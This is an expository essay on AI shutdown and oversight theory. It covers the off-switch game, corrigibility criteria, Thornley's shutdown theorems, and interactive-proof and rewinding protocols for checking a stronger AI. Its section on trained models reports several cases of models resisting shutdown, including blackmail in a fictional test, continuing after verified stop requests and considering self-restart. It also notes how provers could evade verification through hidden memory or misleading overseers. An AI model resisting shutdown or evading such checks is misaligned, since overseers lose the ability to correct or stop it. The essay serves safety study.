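Uncertainty about what people want could give a machine a reason to defer to them, even without anything like a maternal instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that it does for a machine whose goal is to give a person what she wants, but which is unsure what that is. If she judges its proposals correctly, the machine will leave its off switch alone, even if it could easily disable the switch.

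### Act, switch off or wait

A robot is considering an act that will affect a human. It moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The act is worth U to her, where U may be positive or negative, and she gets 0 if the robot is off. The robot's payoff always equals hers, but only she knows U. This knowledge is her only advantage, since the robot can bypass the switch at any time and may be better than her at everything else.

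Suppose the robot believes the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

In the general case, waiting for a human who judges correctly yields the larger of U and 0. This is never less than either, so its average is at least as high as the average from acting or from switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem in decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value.

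The robot waits because the human's decision carries information about U. If the robot treated her use of the switch as a random event unrelated to U, waiting would amount to choosing at random between acting and switching off, which is never better on average than choosing the better of the two.

This result shows that a robot can have a reason to defer to a less intelligent human, because the proof doesn't limit the robot's intelligence. But the proof covers a single decision and assumes that the human makes no mistakes.

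### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

The same thing can happen with an adult. Suppose the act is now worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the human misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad acts. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If the robot waits, she allows most of the good acts, which adds 9(1 − e), and wrongly allows some of the bad ones, which subtracts 2e. Waiting is therefore worth 9 − 11e, so the robot defers only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Above that, it bypasses her because it calculates that she will be better off.

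The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot defers if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

Human error can also make the robot too cautious. In the first example, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, where e is the overseer's error rate, so the robot will switch itself off if e is above about 43 per cent.

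Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ<sup>2</sup>. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ<sup>2</sup>k − |μ|c

Here k measures how sharply the human's chance of approving an act rises with its value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers more readily when it is less certain and when she is more discerning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

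A wider capability gap usually weakens the robot's reason to defer in two ways. A more capable robot learns more about what people want, which lowers σ<sup>2</sup>. It also proposes actions that are harder to judge, which raises the human's error rate. A robot that shares her interests can partly remedy this by explaining its plans clearly, and it has a reason to do so because both of them gain if she makes fewer mistakes.

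Even a human who reasons perfectly may lack information. In the first example, the act is worth −2 on average, so a human who knew only the odds would forbid it. A robot that knew this particular act was worth +10 would get 10 by bypassing her and 0 by waiting. They could agree that the robot will propose only good acts and she will approve them all. The robot would then lose nothing by waiting, but her approval would be a formality. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where each side has private information. It shows that giving either side more information can make the robot wait more or wait less, so an overseer cannot assume that better monitoring will make it more deferential.

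### A fully informed machine

A robot that knew exactly what the human wanted would have nothing to learn from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for her decision is then optimal only if she never errs, and even then the robot gains nothing by it. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

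Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know her preferences perfectly and still lack some fact that she has, such as that a bridge ahead is closed, so it might choose a course that she knows is disastrous. They therefore don't go quite as far as the reply that such a robot needs no off switch because it already does what she wants. The robot has a reason to listen to her for as long as she knows things that it does not. After that, she is safe only because its goal is the right one, and she no longer controls it.

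Designers could instead keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. A company could therefore make its product more useful by removing the extra uncertainty.

The robot might also remove its uncertainty without asking anyone. In the original game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. In the second example, a robot that disabled the switch, found out the truth and carried out only good acts would average 9, compared with 9 − 11e for waiting. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot would give up as much as 0.55 to do this.

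All these robots at least have the right goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens if the programmers make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a machine pursues a goal that only the human fully knows. In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a sign error in the program makes the machine count the −50 as +54.

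The faulty machine takes the risky act whatever she recommends, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. It is still uncertain, but only whether the act is worth 2 or 54, and both values look better than the safe act's. As a result, she loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, an average of 2.5 points a game. She cannot make this up in the other games, because she never wins more than 2.

Carey's objection therefore applies even if the machine is not fully informed, because a machine can be uncertain about many things and still be sure of something false. People want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, but the theorem's guarantee that the button works holds only if the machine's goal and initial beliefs are correct. A machine that was uncertain about everything that could matter would avoid the problem, but Carey argues that nobody could carry out the necessary calculations.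 Programmers would have to use approximations, which could contain their own errors.

Engineers could also program the machine to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. In Carey's example, this lets the human get 0.9 on average, by ordering the safe act and then shutting down any machine that disobeys. This approach fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the button works. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward exactly equal to what it would have received by staying on is more promising, but the machine will still avoid the button if it gains even slightly from doing so, for example by using the button's parts for something else.

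Carey and Everitt later gave a set of conditions under which such a machine shuts down whenever it is certain that an attentive human would ask it to. One is that the machine knows everything the human has observed, which may well be true of a more capable machine. Another is that the human never asks for shutdown when it is not needed, and making the machine more capable does not make that more likely.

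### What a corrigible agent has to do

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky introduced corrigibility as a technical problem in a 2015 paper. They wanted a system that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. For shutdown in particular, they gave five criteria:

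- the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to stop people pressing the button;
- it has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it;
- any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands;
- it otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

An agent that preferred to be off would fail the third criterion. It would be useless and might misbehave on purpose to get shut down. The fifth criterion rules out a machine that never does anything. Soares and colleagues tried to satisfy the criteria by adjusting an agent's utility function, the numbers it assigns to outcomes. At best, they made the agent indifferent between disabling the button and switching itself off.

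*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows why ordinary preferences make the second and third criteria hard to satisfy. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. The choice affects only the probability of shutdown.

Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4. People will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, and with probability 0.1 if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 and interfering is worth 9.4, so the agent interferes. An agent that valued being off at 12 would instead try to get someone to press the button. Thornley's first theorem establishes this result for a wide class of agents, including some that do not assign numbers to outcomes.

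An agent that was exactly indifferent to whether its off button was pressed would have no reason to cause or prevent the press. But a slight improvement to one of the two outcomes would make the agent prefer it. Thornley's second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button.

The third theorem concerns agents that care about the future. If an agent values tomorrow as much as today, it will give up to 2.4 points today to gain the 2.4-point advantage from interfering tomorrow. An agent that values tomorrow half as much as today will give up at most 1.2 points. More patient agents will give up more to control the button, but people will want patient agents for any project that takes months.

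Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these theorems leave out the effect of a request. When Thorstad's dog finds something unpleasant on a walk, it wants to eat it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences will take it into account. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that minded disobeying people would violate this condition.

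This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats Thornley's theorems as proof that machines will resist shutdown. But the reply assumes, as the off-switch game does, that the agent cares about people's preferences and updates its beliefs sensibly, so Carey's objection to the game applies here too. An agent with a sign error in its goal might take an urgent request to stop as evidence that it should continue.

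Thornley proposes giving an agent preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. The agent would then have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if either were made slightly better. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds where they collect coins. The agents chose the length of their run nearly at random and collected coins efficiently within that length.

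Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, but Cullen's agents aim to press it only half the time, however many coins they could gain. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that agents with Thornley's preferences would act as if they were certain to survive a shutdown command even when they had only a very small chance of surviving it. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing the modified goal accepts shutdown.

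### Ranked objectives

Nayebi makes deference an objective in its own right. The agent has five objectives, ranked in this order: wait for human approval, keep the off switch within reach, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The agent adds up its scores on all five, but gives the higher objectives such large weights that success at lower ones can't make up for failing a higher one.

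This requires a limit on how much the task can be worth. If the task's value lies between −10 and 10, disobedience can gain at most 20 points. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off, so with any weight above 10 on deference, disobedience loses more than 20 points. The real weights must also be large enough to offset possible gains on the other objectives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a stricter ranking, in which no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one.

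Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy for this agent is always to wait, keep the switch working and tell the truth. This holds however often the human errs and whatever either side knows, so the 18 per cent limit does not apply. The drawback is that the agent also waits for a human who judges badly. In the second example above, a human who decides by tossing a coin would get 3.5 on average from an agent that deferred to her and 7 from one that bypassed her.

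A corrigible agent can therefore still do harm. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions. The first is that the human switches the agent off whenever she has reason to expect that letting it act would be worse. The second is that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average, which is reasonable for a chatbot but not for an autopilot in mid-flight.

The proof also allows for small errors. In a single round, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the combined error in its objectives and its planning. But the error in its objectives has to be small in every possible situation. Engineers usually measure a trained system's average error on the situations they test, and a system with a low average error can still be badly wrong in a rare case. In Carey's example, the error is far too large for the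 guarantee to apply.

The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker. One of its conditions can hold only if the agent values the next round less than one ninth as much as the present one. Even then, Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each added round. If it starts at one in a million, it passes 100 per cent by the eighth round and then guarantees nothing. A better proof might avoid this, but for now the guarantee covers only extremely impatient agents over a few rounds. Thornley's third theorem gives a reason to expect patience to be a problem.

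Nayebi says that the remaining challenge is the standard machine-learning problem of estimating the five objectives accurately, but that is a large part of the overall problem. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has a similar gap, because it assumes a robot that already shares the human's interests. These results describe how an agent with the right objectives would behave, but not how to train one or how an overseer could confirm that training had worked. The overseer can't always confirm this by reading the agent's code, because the question is undecidable for arbitrary agents.

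### How trained models respond to shutdown

Researchers can at least observe how current models behave when someone tries to stop them. Thorstad describes a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails and inferred that a supervisor was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In another set of tests, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models mathematics problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers explicitly told them to allow the shutdown, two of the three almost always complied, but the third still resisted in most runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether if the instructions explained how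 to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the apparent resistance came from unclear instructions, and notes that none of these problems involved serious harm.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations. They took recordings of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks, inserted a request to stop, and asked seven current models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task. The highest failure rate for any model on one type of task was 11.7 per cent, and no model complied every time.

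Some models confirmed the request was genuine and carried on anyway, often writing that they wanted to finish the task. This resembles the behaviour Thornley's theorems predict for agents that prefer to keep running, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Others said the request looked suspicious, a problem that doesn't arise in the off-switch game, because its robot always knows who is using the switch.

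When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, one model ignored almost half the shutdown requests on one set of tasks. They also hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. The models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey the false ones, so anyone who can get a message to such a model could shut it down. One model stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests.

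These failure rates are low enough for most office work, but they add up for an overseer who often has to stop agents. She can usually end the program from outside, so the tests measure whether a model will stop, not whether it could prevent people from stopping it. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues found that tests based on real conversations with software developers were harder to recognise than those based on standard benchmarks.

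There is also some evidence from outside of testing. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), reported that an internal OpenAI model learned from a workplace chat that a system update would shut it down. The model considered setting up an external job to restart itself, then dropped the idea and warned the researcher it was assisting. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this did not yet count as misalignment, but that a model preparing for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

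## Interactive proofs: a weak verifier checking one untrusted machine

A woman who cannot tell red from green can still find out whether two balls differ in colour. She shows a friend a ball in each hand, puts her hands behind her back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She then shows the balls again and asks whether she swapped them. If he can see a difference, he can answer correctly every time. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

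She learns that the balls differ without ever seeing the difference. A cleverer liar would do no better, because the correct answer depends on a coin flip he cannot see. The test would be worthless if a mirror behind her let him see it.

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, turned this kind of test into a branch of mathematics called interactive proofs. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier asks it random questions before accepting or rejecting. An honest prover must be able to convince her of a true claim. The proof must also have soundness, meaning that she accepts a false claim with at most a small stated probability, whatever the prover does. Her random questions let her check a calculation far too long for her to read, whereas someone checking an ordinary written proof has to read every line.

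### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the most important of these tests, the sum-check protocol, around 1990. Suppose a prover claims to know the total of

g(x, y) = x<sup>2</sup>y + 2x + 3y

over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the total is 11. The verifier could easily add these up herself, but with 60 variables there would be 2<sup>60</sup> cases, or about a billion billion.

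Both parties keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so every number lies between 0 and 100. The protocol then works like this:

1. The prover states the total and sends a polynomial in x, which should be g(x, 0) + g(x, 1).
2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the stated total. She then picks a random number for x, say 5.
3. The prover sends a polynomial in y, which should be g(5, y).
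4. She checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to the first polynomial's value at 5. She then picks a random number for y, say 7.
5. She works out g(5, 7) herself and compares it with the second polynomial's value at 7.

Here are an honest prover and one that claims the total is 12:

| | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Stated total | 11 | 12 |
| First polynomial | x<sup>2</sup> + 4x + 3 | x<sup>2</sup> + 5x + 3 |
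| Its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Its value at 5 | 48 | 53 |
| Second polynomial | 28y + 10 | 33y + 10 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 38 = 48 | 10 + 43 = 53 |
| Its value at 7 | 206, remainder 4 | 241, remainder 39 |
| Verifier's own g(5, 7) | 4 | 4 |

The liar passes every check until the last, where 39 does not match 4. It had to send a false first polynomial, because the true one adds up to 11. Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree at no more than two points, so at least 99 of the 101 choices for x leave the liar with another false claim, in this case 53 instead of 48. The same applies to y, except that the polynomials have degree 1 and agree at no more than one point. The liar's chance of escaping is therefore at most 3/101, or about 3 per cent. With a prime number near a billion instead of 101, the limit would be about three in a billion.

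With 60 variables, the verifier reads 60 short polynomials and evaluates g once. However powerful the prover is, it must send each polynomial before it learns the verifier's next random number. If a lying prover had known that she would pick x = 5, it could have sent a false polynomial that adds up to 12 but has the correct value, 48, at 5. The verifier in sum-check moves last, unlike the ferry pilot, whose opponent could respond after she had set her rudder.

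### What a weak verifier can check

Adi Shamir used the same method to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same (IP = PSPACE). IP contains the problems whose answers a verifier can check by questioning an all-powerful prover, in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

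One such problem is whether the player to move in the board game Hex can force a win from a given position on a board of any size. A written strategy covering every possible reply could be astronomically long. But a superintelligence that had solved the position could convince a patient beginner with a calculator that a forced win exists, and it would almost certainly fail to convince her if there were none.

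The proof translates logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. The verifier can then catch a lie about the total by trying values such as 5 and 7, which have no meaning in logic.

If control means deciding which answers to accept, IP = PSPACE is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's claim that a controller has to be at least as smart as what it controls. But in Shamir's protocol even an honest prover may need exponential time, which no real machine has.

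In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published what is now called a doubly efficient proof, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier much less. They treat a calculation as layers of simple operations. The verifier uses sum-check to reduce a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which she can read herself. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers in the usual way takes a trillion multiplications but only about 15 layers, so checking the result takes little more work than reading the tables. A dishonest prover fails to convince her of a false result even with unlimited computing power.

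### Human judgement as an oracle

These theorems cover calculations that someone can write out in full. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers an AI that drafts a long legal contract, which is correct only if a human expert would approve of every passage. Having the expert read everything would be too expensive. The calculation that decides whether the contract is correct includes "ask the expert" steps, and nobody can write out how the expert reaches an answer. The expert is what computer scientists call an oracle, a source that one can question but not inspect. A database or a laboratory test can also be an oracle.

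Sum-check fails here because it needs a formula. The verifier can evaluate x<sup>2</sup>y at x = 5, but nobody can ask an expert about a passage in which a yes-or-no fact has the value 5. A theorem relativizes if it still holds when the calculation can consult any oracle, and IP = PSPACE does not. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes.

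Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol can efficiently check every calculation that relies on an oracle, such as an expert who answers questions. Suppose the result of a calculation is whether an expert answers yes to an even number of a million unrelated questions. A prover that falsifies one answer reverses the result. A verifier who checks 1,000 answers at random has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one, so to be safe she has to ask nearly all the questions herself. Adding a second machine that argues the opposite case makes efficient checking possible, but only if one of the two is truthful.

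### Results that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and restrict the calculation instead. They call a calculation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If 700 of 1,000 experts approve of a plan, changing 199 answers still leaves a majority in favour, so the majority verdict is 0.199-robust. Chen and colleagues think this is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on a handful of their answers means little.

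The verifier of a robust calculation can rely on spot checks. Suppose the prover writes down an answer to every question and shows that these answers lead to its stated result. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. A random answer is therefore correct with probability less than 1 − ε, and the chance that t random answers are all correct is at most

(1 − ε)<sup>t</sup> ≤ e<sup>−εt</sup>

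This falls to one sixth when t is about 1.8/ε. If ε is 0.1, she needs 18 spot checks, whether the calculation makes a thousand oracle queries or a billion.

But many important questions are not robust. In the contract example, a single bad passage makes the whole contract incorrect. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by asking several experts and taking the majority view. Suppose that nine experts judge each of 1,000 passages. This protects against an occasional careless expert, but a prover can still reverse the verdict by changing five of the 9,000 answers. The verdict survives only four arbitrary changes, so ε is about 0.0004 and the verifier needs about 4,000 spot checks. Asking one expert about all 1,000 passages would take fewer checks. Robustness suits questions about overall quality much better than a search for one fatal flaw. An example is whether most of the advice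 in a long report is sound.

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs to query it only once. People can convert a database to this form, but not an expert's judgement.

### Rewinding the prover

The spot-checking argument has a gap, because a list of a billion answers is too long for the verifier to read. If she asks for only a few, the prover can invent each answer after hearing the question and adapt it to its earlier ones. Chen and colleagues close this gap by making the prover send a short checksum of its answers at the start. Against a prover with unlimited computing power, their verifier's work still grows with the size of the calculation. They have a much faster version, but it is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

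Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use an advantage that a detective lacks with a human suspect. An overseer who runs an AI on her own computer can save its state, ask a question, and then restore the saved state, so that the AI has no memory of the question. The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover computes a long string that contains its answer to every oracle question and a record of the whole calculation. It encodes the string so that two different records give strings that differ in many places, but does not send it.
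2. The verifier tests whether the calculation leads from those answers to the stated result. This is ordinary mathematics, because the answers have taken the oracle's place.
3. She picks about 1.8/ε oracle questions at random, obtains the recorded answers with the prover's help, and puts the same questions to the oracle.
4. She accepts only if every test succeeds and every answer matches.

Before reading each symbol of the string, the verifier resets the prover to its state just after it computed the string. Its reply can then depend on the current question but not on any other, so a prover that invents its replies has no advantage over one that wrote them all down beforehand.

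The verifier accepts a false result in one run with probability at most 1/3. She can reduce this to less than one in three billion by running the protocol 20 times, restoring the prover to its starting state each time. She must first study the calculation's structure, which takes about as long as performing the calculation once, but she can reuse that work for every later input. The time for each later check depends mainly on 1/ε and the length of the input and output.

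Guan and colleagues tested how much computation this takes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels and is right 59.4 per cent of the time. The calculation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its guesses were a particular digit. The number of guesses ranged from 256 to 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million.

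The verifier asked the oracle a median of about 76 questions at every size, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. Because of overhead, checking a small calculation with 256 guesses took nearly 7,000 times as long as doing it directly. Checking became faster than direct calculation at about seven million guesses, and at 67 million it took an eighth as long. The prover, however, needed about 60 times as long as the direct calculation.

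Direct calculation took unrealistically little work in this test because the program looked up guesses it had computed in advance. If each answer came from a large model or a human expert, checking would save work even on much smaller calculations. However, Guan and colleagues chose images whose results were robust, and they acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a simple majority with just as little work by sampling answers herself, without a prover. The protocol is useful for calculations that process the answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions, but the experiment included none of these.

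The guarantee fails completely if the prover has any memory that the verifier does not restore. An AI that could write to a file on another computer would remember the earlier questions and adapt its replies to them. The protocol therefore works only if the overseer already controls the machine the stronger system runs on. This requires much less than controlling everything the system does, and engineers can work on it before the system starts. But an overseer can't use the protocol to establish that control.

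### Unlimited provers and doubtful assumptions

Blockchains already use SNARGs, which are short proofs of long calculations. Their provers also compute a long string, but they commit to it by sending a hash, a short fingerprint of the string. A prover that could find two strings with the same hash could switch between them after seeing the questions. Cryptographers believe that finding two such strings is too hard for any real computer, but nobody has proved it. The security of a SNARG therefore depends on limits to what the stronger party can compute, and a superintelligence might find a method that people have missed.

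In October 2026 an assumption of this general kind appeared to collapse. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had found a faster algorithm, and Anthropic then released its own paper. Their algorithms take

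2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

steps. The exponent still grows with n, but slightly more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

These results were still under review when Guan and colleagues wrote their paper, but the evidence for them is now strong. OpenAI published a version of its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fortnow, one of the inventors of sum-check, said that he had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). He pointed to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues treat the matter as settled in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026).

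The formal review is less advanced. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to lead an independent review, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes them as saying their participation should not be taken as certification. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the results as claims. The refutation is probably correct, but the reviewers have not yet endorsed it.

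It has little direct effect on computer security. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict.

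The episode matters more as a warning, because researchers had relied on the hypothesis in hundreds of papers and AI systems apparently refuted it. Guan and colleagues note that, if the refutations hold, another preprint gives a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. A month later, Anthropic published theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, which is meant to replace elliptic-curve cryptography. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said that these attacks gave no advantage at the key sizes people use.

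None of these discoveries could weaken the rewinding protocol, because its proof holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The protocol doesn't need a hash because it restores the prover's state, which prevents the prover from switching strings. This also saves computation. When Guan and colleagues converted Flock, one of the fastest SNARGs, to use rewinding, its prover ran about twice as fast.

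### When the verifier makes mistakes

In all these proofs the verifier carries out her checks perfectly, which a program can do but a tired person cannot. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a human who questions a language model and sometimes gets a check wrong. She accepts the model's claim after it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if it fails one or if she runs out of time.

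Suppose that each check exposes a false claim half the time and wrongly rejects a true one 1 per cent of the time. A false claim then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing ten checks, and a true claim has a 90 per cent chance. With 50 checks, almost no false claims would pass, but a true claim would have only a 61 per cent chance. More checking therefore makes the verifier safer but the AI less useful to her, and beyond some point she would reject most of its correct answers.

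Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that a person accepts a false claim from a dishonest model. The limit holds whatever strategy the model uses, even if the person chooses her questions in response to its answers. Their guarantee for true claims assumes an honest model, and it weakens if the model answers badly or the person makes mistakes. They also show when several small checks are better than one large check requiring the same total effort. In one example, with assumed figures for mental effort, a person verifying the product of two tables of numbers meets the targets with five small random checks but not by multiplying the tables herself.

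These guarantees assume values for how often a check catches a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. The first rate can be low. If a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and violates one, checking one requirement at random finds the violation only 2 per cent of the time, so the organiser would do better to check all 50. Sum-check avoids this problem because its arithmetic makes a single false claim produce errors at almost every point the verifier might pick.

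The second figure is hard to know in advance, and a clever model might raise it by giving answers that are tedious or confusing to check. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with a second language model as the verifier. For some pairs of models, but not for others, the answers it accepted without requesting changes were more accurate than the rest. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how often human verifiers make mistakes.

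### Checking data the verifier may not see

An overseer may also have to check an answer without seeing the data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a company that wants to show a partner that its AI has designed a promising drug. Giving the partner a sample to test would let it work out the molecule's structure, which is a trade secret. For ordinary calculations, cryptographers know how to give zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true. The paper proves that no method can provide such proofs for every calculation that uses an oracle, even if the verifier can work for much longer than the calculation itself takes.

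The proof uses an enormous table of random bits, with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test. A zero means that the molecule passes the test. The company claims to know a row that contains only zeros. A dishonest company could pick any row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest one would. The partner can expose the lie only by looking up an entry in that row of the real table, which requires knowing which row it is. Any protocol that catches a dishonest company therefore also reveals an honest company's secret. The same result holds if a second machine argues against the first.

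The laboratory could avoid this by digitally signing each test result. The company could then prove that it holds a full set of signed results without revealing which molecule they concern. This method also checks calculations that are not robust, such as counting a million yes answers, because the prover cannot alter even one signed answer. But the verifier has to trust the signer to keep the signing key secret, and the security proof again assumes that the prover cannot break certain cryptography.

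### How long the guarantee lasts, and what it leaves out

An overseer who uses the rewinding protocol can keep her total risk of accepting a false answer small forever. She can allow the first check a 1 in 2,000 chance of error, the second 1 in 6,000, and the nth 1 in 1,000 × n × (n + 1). These chances never add up to more than 1 in 1,000, however many checks she makes. The first check takes seven runs of the protocol and the billionth takes 45, so the number of runs rises very slowly. The gap in computing power between her and the machine can be any size and keep growing. Within the model, this proves that she can indefinitely control which answers she accepts.

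The risks outside the model do not shrink in the same way. Each check needs a robust calculation, random numbers that the prover cannot predict, and a computer that actually restores the prover's state. If there were a constant yearly chance of someone misconfiguring the computer, that would eventually become the main risk.

The guarantee also covers only whether an answer is the correct output of a defined calculation. An AI could prove it has found the cheapest route for a power line while using the same network connection to copy itself elsewhere. It could also correctly answer a badly chosen question, for example by finding a route that is cheap only because the calculation left out the cost of fires.

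When the oracle is a person, the theorem treats that person's judgement as the truth. If an AI writes a passage that misleads the person into approving it, the passage counts as correct and the proof still holds. The theorem also assumes that the person's answers never depend on earlier questions, although people get tired and change their minds.

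## Debate: a weak judge with two strong machines

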